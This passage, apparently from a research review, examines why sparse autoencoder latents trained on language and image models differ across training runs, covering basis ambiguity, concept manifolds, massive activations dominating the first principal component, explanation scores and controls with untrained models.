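The unstable latents occupy 20% to 27% fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. The stable latents have an effective rank of about 0.80 of the dimension, which need not mean that they avoid part of the space, because 768 random directions in 768 dimensions have about the same effective rank.

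In the second test, Gerasimov and colleagues checked whether the unstable latents occupy the same dimensions in every run. They took the $r$ leading singular directions of one run's unstable latents and calculated how much of the squared length of another run's unstable latents lay in the subspace those directions span. This is the subspace agreement defined above, applied to the leading directions. They compared the result with the share that each run's own leading directions capture, averaging over all pairs of runs. At each value of $r$, the leading directions from one run accurately approximated the subspaces of the others, for unstable as well as stable latents.

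Third, they trained a logistic regression classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors alone. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that the classifier flags. F1 was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and 0.67 for those that reappeared in at most 10% of runs. Flagging every latent would score about 0.2. A classifier trained on one run worked almost equally well on another, so unstable latents tend to point into the same region in every run.

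### A synthetic model of the ambiguity

To check that basis ambiguity can produce such results, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial 32-dimensional activations, each the sum of eight features from a known dictionary of 100. The directions of 80 features were unrestricted. The other 20 all lay in one plane, which violates the spark condition, so the uniqueness theorem does not apply to this dictionary.

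TopK SAEs trained on these activations recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared with probability of only about 0.25 and matched the true features less well. The subspace these latents spanned was still more similar between runs than a random baseline. The same pattern appeared with other values of $k$ and other subspace dimensions.

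Rotation within the plane probably does not explain all of this instability. Even three evenly spaced latents would reappear 76% of the time after a random rotation, and more latents in the plane would raise that percentage. The learned latents may therefore also point partly out of the plane, in directions that differ between runs.

The 20 features are still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations on which the SAE used exactly one unstable latent, and added that latent's contribution to the reconstruction error. If the SAE represents the other features correctly, the sum is the true feature from the plane. Clustering these sums gave directions much closer to the true features than the original latents were. This suggests the ambiguity comes from the SAE and its objective, not from a lack of information in the activations. The method works only if the number of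 missing features is known in advance. When they held the new directions fixed and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve, so the objective seems to favor the true directions only weakly, if at all.

The model shows that basis ambiguity alone can produce unstable latents, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove every unstable latent in a real SAE arises this way. The ambiguous features in the model also fill only 2 of 32 dimensions, while the unstable latents in GPT-2 have an effective rank of about 450 to 500 out of 768.

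### How much agreement is due to chance

Subspaces this large overlap substantially even by chance. A random subspace of $r$ dimensions captures on average a share $r/d$ of the squared length of any vector in $d$ dimensions. With 500 of 768 dimensions, this is 65%. The leading directions of a trained dictionary should capture even more, because decoder vectors tend to follow the directions in which the activations vary most. Two runs could therefore score well without any special relationship between their unstable latents.

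A good control would project one run's unstable latents onto the leading directions of another run's stable latents. If these captured as much as the leading directions of that run's unstable latents, the unstable latents would have no subspace of their own. A second control would compare stable and unstable latents that fire equally often. Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones, and rare latents might occupy fewer dimensions whether or not they reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues report neither control. They matched the sets by size but not by frequency, and their random baseline for subspace similarity covers only the synthetic model.

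The classifier is better evidence than the singular-vector test because it distinguishes unstable latents from the others in the same SAE, which it could not do if all latents pointed into the same region. But unstable latents from different runs could share a region without representing the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents may lie in directions to which the squared error gives little weight. If so, each run could leave poorly trained latents in those directions.

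*PhysSAE* interprets a mean cosine of about 0.35 between matched latents as a sign that seeds find "different but equally valid decompositions" of one space, but poorly trained latents would also lower the cosine. A shared span is not enough to distinguish these explanations either, because *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that latents with the same decoder directions can fire on entirely different inputs.

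### Concepts that form curves

Independent evidence suggests that some features have more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied concepts whose activations lie on manifolds, meaning curved surfaces with few dimensions. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for days of the week form a circle and those for years form a helix. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, gradually changes the model's predictions, so the curves affect its behaviour.

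An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains the circle, with the same group used at every point, but different sets of directions can span the same plane. Alternatively, each latent can fire on only one stretch of the circle, but the boundaries between stretches can fall in different places. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different runs can therefore learn different but equally valid dictionaries.

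They trained five types of SAE on that layer, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and found a mixture of the two solutions. When they reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of its most useful latents, the explained variance kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions. The latents overlapped and were partly redundant. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit and fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

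Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why one feature can take up so many latents. Suppose that a feature has $m$ dimensions, that its activations have length $t$ and cover at least a small patch of directions, and that only $k < m$ latents can be active for it at once. To keep the reconstruction error below $\varepsilon$, the SAE then needs at least

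$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(m-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. With one active latent, halving the error doubles this minimum for a feature with two dimensions and quadruples it for one with three. Once $k$ reaches $m$, the feature needs only $m$ latents if they can take negative values. However, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that an L1 penalty can still favour additional directions within the subspace, even when the existing ones already reconstruct the feature exactly. They do not show this for TopK.

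Their example from Mistral-7B, another language model, shows how widely an SAE can spread one concept across its latents. They selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the model's representation of months accounted for only 28% of the total activation of all 77.

However, when many latents cover a curve, they can still match across runs. If 50 latents point in evenly spaced directions around a plane, neighbours are 7.2 degrees apart. If a second run learned the same arrangement rotated by any angle within the plane, every latent would have a counterpart within 3.6 degrees, with a cosine above 0.99. Manifolds can therefore explain missing matches only if the latents are widely spaced or the subspace has more than two dimensions.

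Bhalla and colleagues also compared their SAEs with each other. Decoder directions agreed only weakly, and activations on random text agreed slightly more. Agreement was strong when the comparison used only points on one manifold. This fits the idea that SAEs share the geometry of a concept but not the individual latents. But they compared different types of SAE, not different seeds. Also, any SAE that reconstructs a manifold well has to preserve its geometry in some form, so good reconstruction partly explains the strong agreement.

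### A test on individual concepts

A subspace with hundreds of dimensions can contain many features, so we can't infer from the GPT-2 result whether a particular concept recurs as a small subspace. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with three TopK SAEs of 2,048 latents each, trained on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Four latents responded to amino acids that bind zinc, and a fifth to a histidine in a catalytic motif of kinases, a family of enzymes. Biological annotations or known sequence patterns confirmed all five, but their mean cosine similarity to their matches in the other runs was only 0.21 to 0.41.

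For each of these latents, Jedryszek and Crook collected from each run up to eight latents whose firing correlated most strongly with it. They compared the subspaces spanned by these groups using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The score is the mean squared cosine of these angles.

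| Groups compared | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Random subspaces with eight dimensions | About 0.02 |
| The five zinc and kinase latents | 0.13 |
| Latents that failed an interpretability test | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| Latents for single amino acids | 0.36 |
| Artificially rotated copy of the same subspace | 1.00 |

The last row shows that the measure detects a pure rotation. The five latents scored well below the latents for single amino acids and no higher than uninterpretable ones, so the test gave no evidence that their concepts recur as subspaces. Their low scores do not seem to be due to rare firing, because scores did not depend on firing frequency.

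Grouping latents by firing may have hidden some agreement, though. The amino-acid latents scored 0.85 when grouped by decoder direction instead, so grouping by firing lowers the score even for latents that recur. It can also miss latents that tile a manifold, because latents that cover different parts of it may never fire together. The experiment used only one group size and one minimum correlation, and five latents are a small sample. These SAEs were also barely sparse, with 256 active latents in a space of 384 dimensions. The result therefore counts against basis ambiguity for these five concepts, but only weakly against it in general.

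### The objection from crowding

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that crowded latents recur more often than isolated ones. This seems to count against free rotation within shared subspaces, but it does not rule it out alone. As the example with 50 latents shows, a crowded subspace can provide a close match after any rotation, even if the two matched latents represent different parts of it.

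Comparing activations can distinguish a real counterpart from a nearby substitute. Suppose latents tile a circle in equal stretches and a second run shifts the tiling by a random amount. At the median, a latent would share 75% of its stretch with its best match and 25% with its second-best. If latents are simply on or off and rarely fire, the correlations between their activations would be about 0.75 and 0.25. The paper's median correlations, 0.90 and at most 0.03, are much further apart. The runs therefore placed these latents in nearly the same positions, which is not what we would expect if the tiling rotated freely between runs. All runs received the data in the same order, which may have brought the positions closer together.

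The paper presents this as evidence that shared subspaces do not explain its results. The evidence is convincing for the latents checked, but these were all stable, with matches in both other runs. Basis ambiguity is meant to explain the unstable latents, which have no such matches to check. The result therefore does not rule out rotation as the reason isolated latents fail to recur.

The two geometric findings are also compatible, because unstable latents can occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones and still have fewer close neighbours if there are fewer of them per dimension. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 1,600 unstable latents have an effective rank of about 500, or roughly three latents per effective dimension. There are about 8,600 stable latents, or more than ten for each of the 768 dimensions.

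A more direct test would compare the summed contributions of groups of unstable latents on each token. In the planar example, the contributions of the two groups always add up to the same vector, although no latent in one group matches a latent in the other. Li's experiments on image models, which replaced single latents with combinations from another run, cannot detect this kind of agreement, because no fixed weighting of the second run's three latents reproduces the contribution of one first-run latent on every activation.

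## Why the most influential latents can be the least reproducible

Runs can disagree even on the latents that most influence the model. Delisle and Tan removed latents from an SAE's reconstruction one at a time and measured how much worse the language model then predicted the next token. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effect had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. This seems to happen because a few enormous values in the model's activations make a single direction account for nearly all the variance.

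### Massive activations

A few coordinates of a few activation vectors can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four per text, always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

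These values hardly change from text to text. When Sun and colleagues set the four numbers to zero, the model's predictions collapsed, but setting them to their averages made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to use them as constants. The values also turn the tokens that carry them into attention sinks, which receive most of the other tokens' attention in later layers.

Whether a token develops massive activations depends more on its position than on the word itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), 99.65% of the tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary develop them when they come first. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention transforms it in the same way in every text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge in one layer, after which the first token's activation points in almost the same direction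 whatever the input. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces their onset to one coordinate of the vector entering that layer's MLP, which triggers them once it is extreme enough.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and a small group of distant vectors can determine it. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, about 1.4% of tokens have very large activations. If the distance between these tokens and the rest is 47 times the typical distance of the rest from their own average, the variance along the direction between the two groups is $0.014 \times 0.986 \times 47^2 \approx 30$ times the remaining variance, or 97% of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a related result for the tokens of one text. If the first token's activation has squared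 length $M$ and the squared lengths of the others add up to $R$, a single direction accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total squared length.

At the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. This dominance comes from training. At the middle layer of Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 92% in the trained model but only about 4% in randomly initialised copies.

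### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector at right angles to it. An SAE can reconstruct the signal $av$ with one latent that has decoder vector $v$ and value $a$, or with two latents that each have the value $a/\sqrt2$:

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} \;+\; \frac{a}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}$$

This is the 45-degree case of the construction that showed why TopK leaves many solutions equally good, while an L1 penalty favours the single latent (the penalty is $a$ instead of $\sqrt2\,a$). At this angle, if two runs use perpendicular directions $u$ and $u'$, their latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the runs share neither latent.

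The example also shows why removing one of these latents does so much damage. The remaining latent contributes $\frac{a}{2}(v-u)$, so half the signal is missing and an error of size $a/2$ appears along $u$, where the original activation had no component. When $a$ is massive, this error can be much larger than the token's ordinary content. Removing both latents loses the whole signal but leaves no error along $u$.

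Delisle and Tan checked this by splitting each top-50 latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. Removing only the second part left the reconstruction of PC1 intact, yet it reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the damage therefore comes from breaking the cancellation between latents. PC1 itself still matters, however. When they removed the contributions of all 50 latents in Qwen at once, the parts along PC1 mattered more than the rest.

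A latent's alignment with PC1 is the squared cosine between its decoder vector and $v$. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the dictionary's usual rate, but partly aligned ones, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, recur at most 2.6% of the time. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents. Five of the ten dictionaries also have one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recur in every run. They recur more often than tiles because only strongly aligned latents can reach a cosine similarity of 0.7 through PC1 alone. If two latents have the same alignment and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity equals that alignment.

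On tokens with a massive activation, the SAEs use almost all their active latents on this one direction. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents have an alignment of at least 0.01. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found related behaviour in a BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B. They compared this SAE with one whose encoder depends much less on an activation's length, so the comparison was between types of SAE rather than seeds. Latents in the ordinary SAE that had no counterpart in the other fired 22 times as much on the longest quarter of activations as on the shortest.

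### The top 50 in ten models

Delisle and Tan define a latent's importance as the increase in the model's prediction loss when they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, they report that 5% to 11% of the 50 most important latents have counterparts, compared with 47% to 63% of all live latents. The table uses their ranking of every live latent, which gives a range of 4% to 13% for these five models. The last two columns show the results of two repairs: leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking, and removing PC1 before training.

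| Model | Variance along PC1 | All live latents shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50, aligned latents left out | Top 50, PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
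| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0% | 13.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

Important latents recur less often than average in every model where PC1 accounts for at least 93% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, 38% of important latents recur, compared with 56% of all latents. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, important latents recur more often than average. The same contrast appears within Pythia-1.4B, which suggests that differences between model families don't fully explain it. At that model's last layer, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 latents recur without any repair.

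The Gemma SAEs may also represent PC1 more consistently. The Gemma-2 2B dictionary has two latents strongly aligned with PC1. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found a pair of latents in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs that reconstructs most of PC1. The two latents have nearly opposite directions, one for each sign of PC1.

Llama is harder to explain. Delisle and Tan point out that its massive activations occur at the special token that opens each text, so its tiles fire almost exclusively there. But GPT-2's massive activations are also confined to the first position, and its top 50 recur far less often. In both models, PC1's share of the variance falls from about 97% to 3% or 4% when the first position is excluded. Excluding that position when ranking GPT-2's latents raises the shared part of the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, without retraining. In Qwen,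 PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance at the remaining positions, so the same exclusion would not remove its dominance.

The result also depends on how influence is measured. Setting a tile to zero breaks the cancellation completely. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. Massive activations are nearly constant, so the replacements were probably close to the originals. Under this measure, the top 50 recurred less often than the other tested latents only in Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and, by a small margin, Qwen. The Gemma exceptions also depend on the measure. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by their activation times the gradient of the loss, 45.5% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2 2B and 16% in Gemma-2 9B, below the 58% for all live latents.

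### The effect of penalising activation size

If the problem arises because TopK allows more than one solution, an L1 penalty should reduce it. The next table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents shared between runs under five sparsity rules. For this comparison, Delisle and Tan ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest average squared activation, so the TopK figures differ from those above, most for Llama.

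| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 86.0 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.0 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
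| Gemma-2 9B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 95.0 |

ReLU SAEs, which also agree more across the whole dictionary, share at least 95% of their top 50 latents in every model. Gated SAEs vary widely and are sensitive to their settings. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased their overlap from 15% to 77%.

Changing the sparsity rule changes many things at once, so the more direct test adds an L1 penalty to TopK. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan trained five runs at each penalty strength, with the data in the same order:

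| Penalty coefficient | Top 50 shared | L0 | Unexplained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

The penalty made the most important latents reproducible with almost no loss of sparsity or reconstruction quality. It had a similar effect on Pythia-1.4B, where a coefficient of 0.1 raised the reproducible share from 10% to 94%. But the right strength depends on the training procedure. In another GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of gradients, a coefficient of 0.3 left almost no latents active.

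This result differs from the simple example, in which the penalty favours one latent along PC1. Latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 increased from 65 to about 1,300 per run and still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now had counterparts, compared with 3% before, and their directions outside PC1 had also become similar across runs. The penalty therefore seems to make different runs learn the same partly aligned latents, which an isolated signal cannot explain.

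An experiment with Gated SAEs gives more specific evidence for the role of activation size. On GPT-2, a penalty of 0.1 on the latents' values raised the overlap between runs' top 50 latents from 11% to 89% when it could change only the parameters that set those values. The overlap was 10% when the penalty acted only through the encoder weights that the gate also uses.

### Two repairs

The more thorough fix removes PC1 before training. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on the rest, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the models where the top 50 latents had recurred less often than average, at least 73% of those latents now recur.

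The repair also improves reconstruction. The unexplained variance outside PC1 falls by 0.8% to 4.9% in most models and by 33.9% in Qwen, where replacing the model's activations with reconstructions also does 44% less damage to its predictions. The repaired SAE has a small advantage because it stores the PC1 component in addition to its 64 latents. With $k$ reduced to 63 to compensate, it keeps 68% to 80% of the improvement in three models and 99% in Qwen.

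A less demanding alternative is to initialise one latent along PC1. On GPT-2, this raised the proportion of the top 50 latents shared between runs from 5.5% to 68% and reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one. But it also raised the unexplained variance outside PC1 from 14.9% to 16.5%, and about a quarter fewer latents stayed alive.

The other repair requires no training. It excludes latents with an alignment of at least 0.01 from the ranking, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents. Removing latents that rarely recur is bound to help somewhat, but the new top 50 also recur much more often than the average latent (77.5% against 46.6% in GPT-2). Among the remaining latents, the most important ones therefore tend to be more reproducible. The new top 50 have smaller individual effects than the old, averaging 0.013 nats (the unit of prediction loss) in GPT-2 instead of 0.097.

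These latents have smaller effects but are no less useful. Delisle and Tan picked five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their values from one sentence to another, to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. When aligned latents were excluded from the ranking, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. Using the matching latents from another run gave nearly the same success rates.

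### Why stable latents still carry most of the reconstruction

PC1 explains the disagreement among the most influential latents but little of the disagreement across whole dictionaries. GPT-2's 65 or so tiles make up about 2% of its live latents, so even if all of them recurred, the overall share would rise by only about two percentage points. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1, the share of all live latents with counterparts was still between 44% and 68% in the language models. It rose markedly only in Qwen, from 47.8% to 61.4%, and fell slightly in GPT-2. In the image model DINOv2, it fell from 28.8% to 16.6%.

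Because there are few tiles, these results are also compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents carry most of the reconstruction. They removed random samples of stable and unstable latents, so the few most influential ones had little effect on the result. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive rank correlation between importance and reproducibility, from 0.11 to 0.19 in every model. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the 50 most important latents recur, compared with 46% of the top 150, 60% of the top 300 and 47% of all live latents.

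PC1 may also have played a smaller part in the activations that Gerasimov and colleagues used. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance and an SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} \approx (1-w) \times \text{unexplained share outside PC1}$$

Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAEs leave 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but only 0.4% of the total variance. Their Qwen SAEs leave 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but only 0.04% of the total. Gerasimov and colleagues report an explained variance of 0.892 for their main GPT-2 SAEs, which are one layer later. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance at that layer, reconstructing PC1 alone would have explained more than that.

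## Whether unshared latents are less meaningful

Even if stable latents account for most of the reconstruction, unshared latents may still be meaningful in any of three senses. A latent is explainable if a person or a language model can describe when it fires, functional if removing it changes the model's behaviour, and learned if it reflects something the model acquired in training rather than a property of the text or an accident of the SAE. On average, unshared latents have lower explanation scores and much less effect on the model's output, though many are easy to explain. Experiments on where latents come from have tested only whole dictionaries, rather than shared and unshared latents separately.

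### Explainable, functional and learned latents

A latent can be easy to explain without reflecting anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B, which still had its random starting weights. One latent fired on the word "papers".

A latent can also be functional without representing a feature of its own. In GPT-2, some latents along PC1 partly cancel each other, and removing one of them does great damage, even though each run builds that direction from different latents.

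Other latents recur but are hard to explain. In a blog post on the Pythia SAEs, EleutherAI reports that the latents with the lowest explanation scores fired most often. This held even among latents that closely matched one in another run. The post suggests that the explanation method may work poorly on these latents, or that they may have no simple description. Because they recur, at least some of them probably reflect something in the model.

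### Explanation scores

Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B explain the latents of two SAEs for Pythia's sixth MLP, using 40 examples of each latent's activity. The same model then used each explanation to predict which of 200 texts activated the latent. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The detection scores averaged 0.72, and a quarter of the latents scored above 0.8.

Latents that recurred in more of the nine runs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one run also scored well. For example, one latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865, or 173 correct judgements out of 200. Its partner in the other run responds to characters inside longer words, and its explanation scored 0.56. The two latents have a similarity of 0.10, below the 0.15 that a latent's best match among random directions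 would reach.

The second run may still represent these country names in some other way. In all three poorly matched pairs that Paulo and Belrose print, the first run's latent concerns legal text, so the runs may have divided up legal language differently. Because Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for contrast, they show that explainable unshared latents exist, but not how common such latents are.

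Firing frequency could explain part of the difference in average scores, because many unshared latents in these SAEs fire relatively often, and latents that fire often tend to score badly. Neither text compares shared and unshared latents that fire equally often.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a larger difference on GPT-2, where unstable latents fire less often than stable ones. They used another language model, Qwen3-32B, and tested each explanation on 14 short texts. Stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score. The underlying difference in accuracy may be modest, because a perfect score requires all 14 answers to be correct. An evaluator that is right 95% of the time gets a perfect score in 49% of cases, while one that is right 85% of the time gets it in only 10%.

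The explanations also differ in content. Typical unstable latents fire on words that begin with "Tor" or "Tro", while typical stable ones fire on reflexive pronouns or on the phrase "so as to". Gerasimov and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in explanations with a detection score above 0.7:

| Word in the explanation | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 95% or more |
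|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Number of latents | 1,020 | 220 | 1,053 | 6,547 |

Much of the change is between the first two columns. Latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs are still very unreliable, but their explanations mention phrases five times as often as those of latents that reappear in fewer than 5%. The emphasis on spelling is therefore strongest among latents that almost never recur.

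The cutoff of 0.7 is lenient. As the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 texts were chosen because the latent fires on them, so an evaluator that always answered "yes" would score about 0.86. The table therefore includes some poor explanations.

GPT-5 could often tell stable latents from unstable ones by their explanations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues gave it 100 explanations, half from each group, labelled 0 or 1 without saying what the labels meant. They then asked it to label 100 more, split the same way, and it got 88 right.

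Even so, an explanation about spelling is weak evidence that a particular latent is unstable, because stable latents are much more common. The percentages in the table correspond to about 740 stable latents and about 400 unstable ones with "substring" in their explanations. Similarly, if GPT-5 had the same error rate on all the latents in the two end columns, nearly half of those it labelled unstable would be stable.

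A latent with a simple explanation can still be useful. For example, a latent for words that begin with "Tor" can help a language model predict the rest of a word from its first piece, which it often has to do.

Across whole dictionaries, better agreement does not reliably come with better explanations. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data steadily increased the share of latents that matched a reference SAE but did not consistently improve explanation scores. In several settings, the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Choosing training activations that lay far apart raised explanation scores in 79% of comparisons, although it generally made reconstruction worse.

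### Removing stable and unstable latents

To compare how much the two groups matter to GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues set latents to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They masked $N$ randomly chosen stable latents or $4N$ randomly chosen unstable ones, and repeated the draw ten times for each $N$. They then measured two things:

- the explained variance of the reconstruction that remained
- GPT-2's next-token loss when this reconstruction replaced its own activations at layer 7.

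The experiment masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to compensate for the unstable latents' lower firing frequency. This more than compensates, because stable latents fire only about 2.4 times as often, so the masked unstable group fires about 1.6 times as often in total as the masked stable group. Even so, masking the unstable group reduced explained variance only slightly and worsened the model's predictions only modestly. Masking the smaller stable group did much more damage on both measures.

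This is good evidence that a typical unstable latent matters less than a typical stable one. But Delisle and Tan found that the few most influential latents can be the least reproducible.

The result is also weaker evidence about a latent's origin than it may seem, because a small effect could itself cause instability. Squared error gives little weight to weak signals. If one feature is half as strong as another and equally frequent, ignoring it adds only a quarter as much error. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder less strongly to represent the weaker feature, or to get its direction right, even if the model learned both. In that case, low influence and poor reproducibility would both result from the feature's weakness, and neither would show that a latent is an accident.

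Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that unstable directions are useful. They initialized an SAE with latents that all had a reappearance probability of roughly 0.3 or more, then trained it briefly. Some latents moved towards directions that recur less often. Since the SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, these directions probably help it do so, though the shift alone does not measure how much.

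However, a latent that helps reconstruction need not match a true feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

Li's experiments on image models also link reproducibility to reconstruction. Li selected latents whose removal had the same effect as removing their match in all four other runs. These latents reconstructed more variance than any of 200 random sets of the same size in all five SAEs for layer 6 of DINOv2 and in four of the five for SigLIP.

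Li confirmed that latents with matching decoder directions can have different effects on the model's output. Li copied each SAE and reassigned the encoder vectors and biases to different latents, leaving the decoder vectors in place. Every latent still had a perfect match by decoder direction, but none of the 640 pairs tested had the same effect.

### SAEs trained on untrained models

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores can show that latents reflect something a model has learned. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They mainly used a "fuzzing" score. To compute it, they gave a language model the explanation and text with some tokens marked, and had it predict whether the marks were correct.

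The trained and random versions of the larger models scored similarly, but for Pythia-70M the random versions scored lower. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A likely explanation is that most words are rare and a network with random weights still receives the same vector each time a given token appears. An SAE can therefore learn latents for individual tokens even if the network has learned nothing. When Heap and colleagues instead fed a trained model fresh random noise for every token, the scores fell to near chance. They also built toy models in which a random network preserves or increases the sparse structure of its input, but they did not determine which effect matters more in Pythia.

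A different measure, token entropy, did separate trained from random models. It is low when a latent fires on only one or a few different tokens and high when its activity is spread over many. In the trained models it rose from layer to layer, while in the random models latents mostly stayed tied to particular tokens. Some latents in trained Pythia-6.9B fired on many different tokens and still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average explanation score does not prove that SAEs learn more from a trained model than from a random one. Given these results, they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

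In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, stability also distinguished the trained model from a randomly initialised one, for which it collapsed. Latents in SAEs for the random model could still reach high detection scores, so explanation scores would not have shown this difference.

In the control experiment, SAEs for an untrained model produced mostly unstable latents, but SAEs for a trained model could produce unstable latents for other reasons. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether all, some or none of the trained GPT-2's unstable latents reflect something it learned.

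The width of the SAE might also explain part of the collapse. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, but the SAE had only 16,384 latents, so it could not have a separate latent for every token. Different runs could have selected or combined tokens differently, which would make their latents unstable even though the tokens are definite features of the text. Training SAEs with more than 50,257 latents on the random model would test this.

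### From "unshared" to "artefact"

The argument for dismissing unshared latents can be written in four steps:

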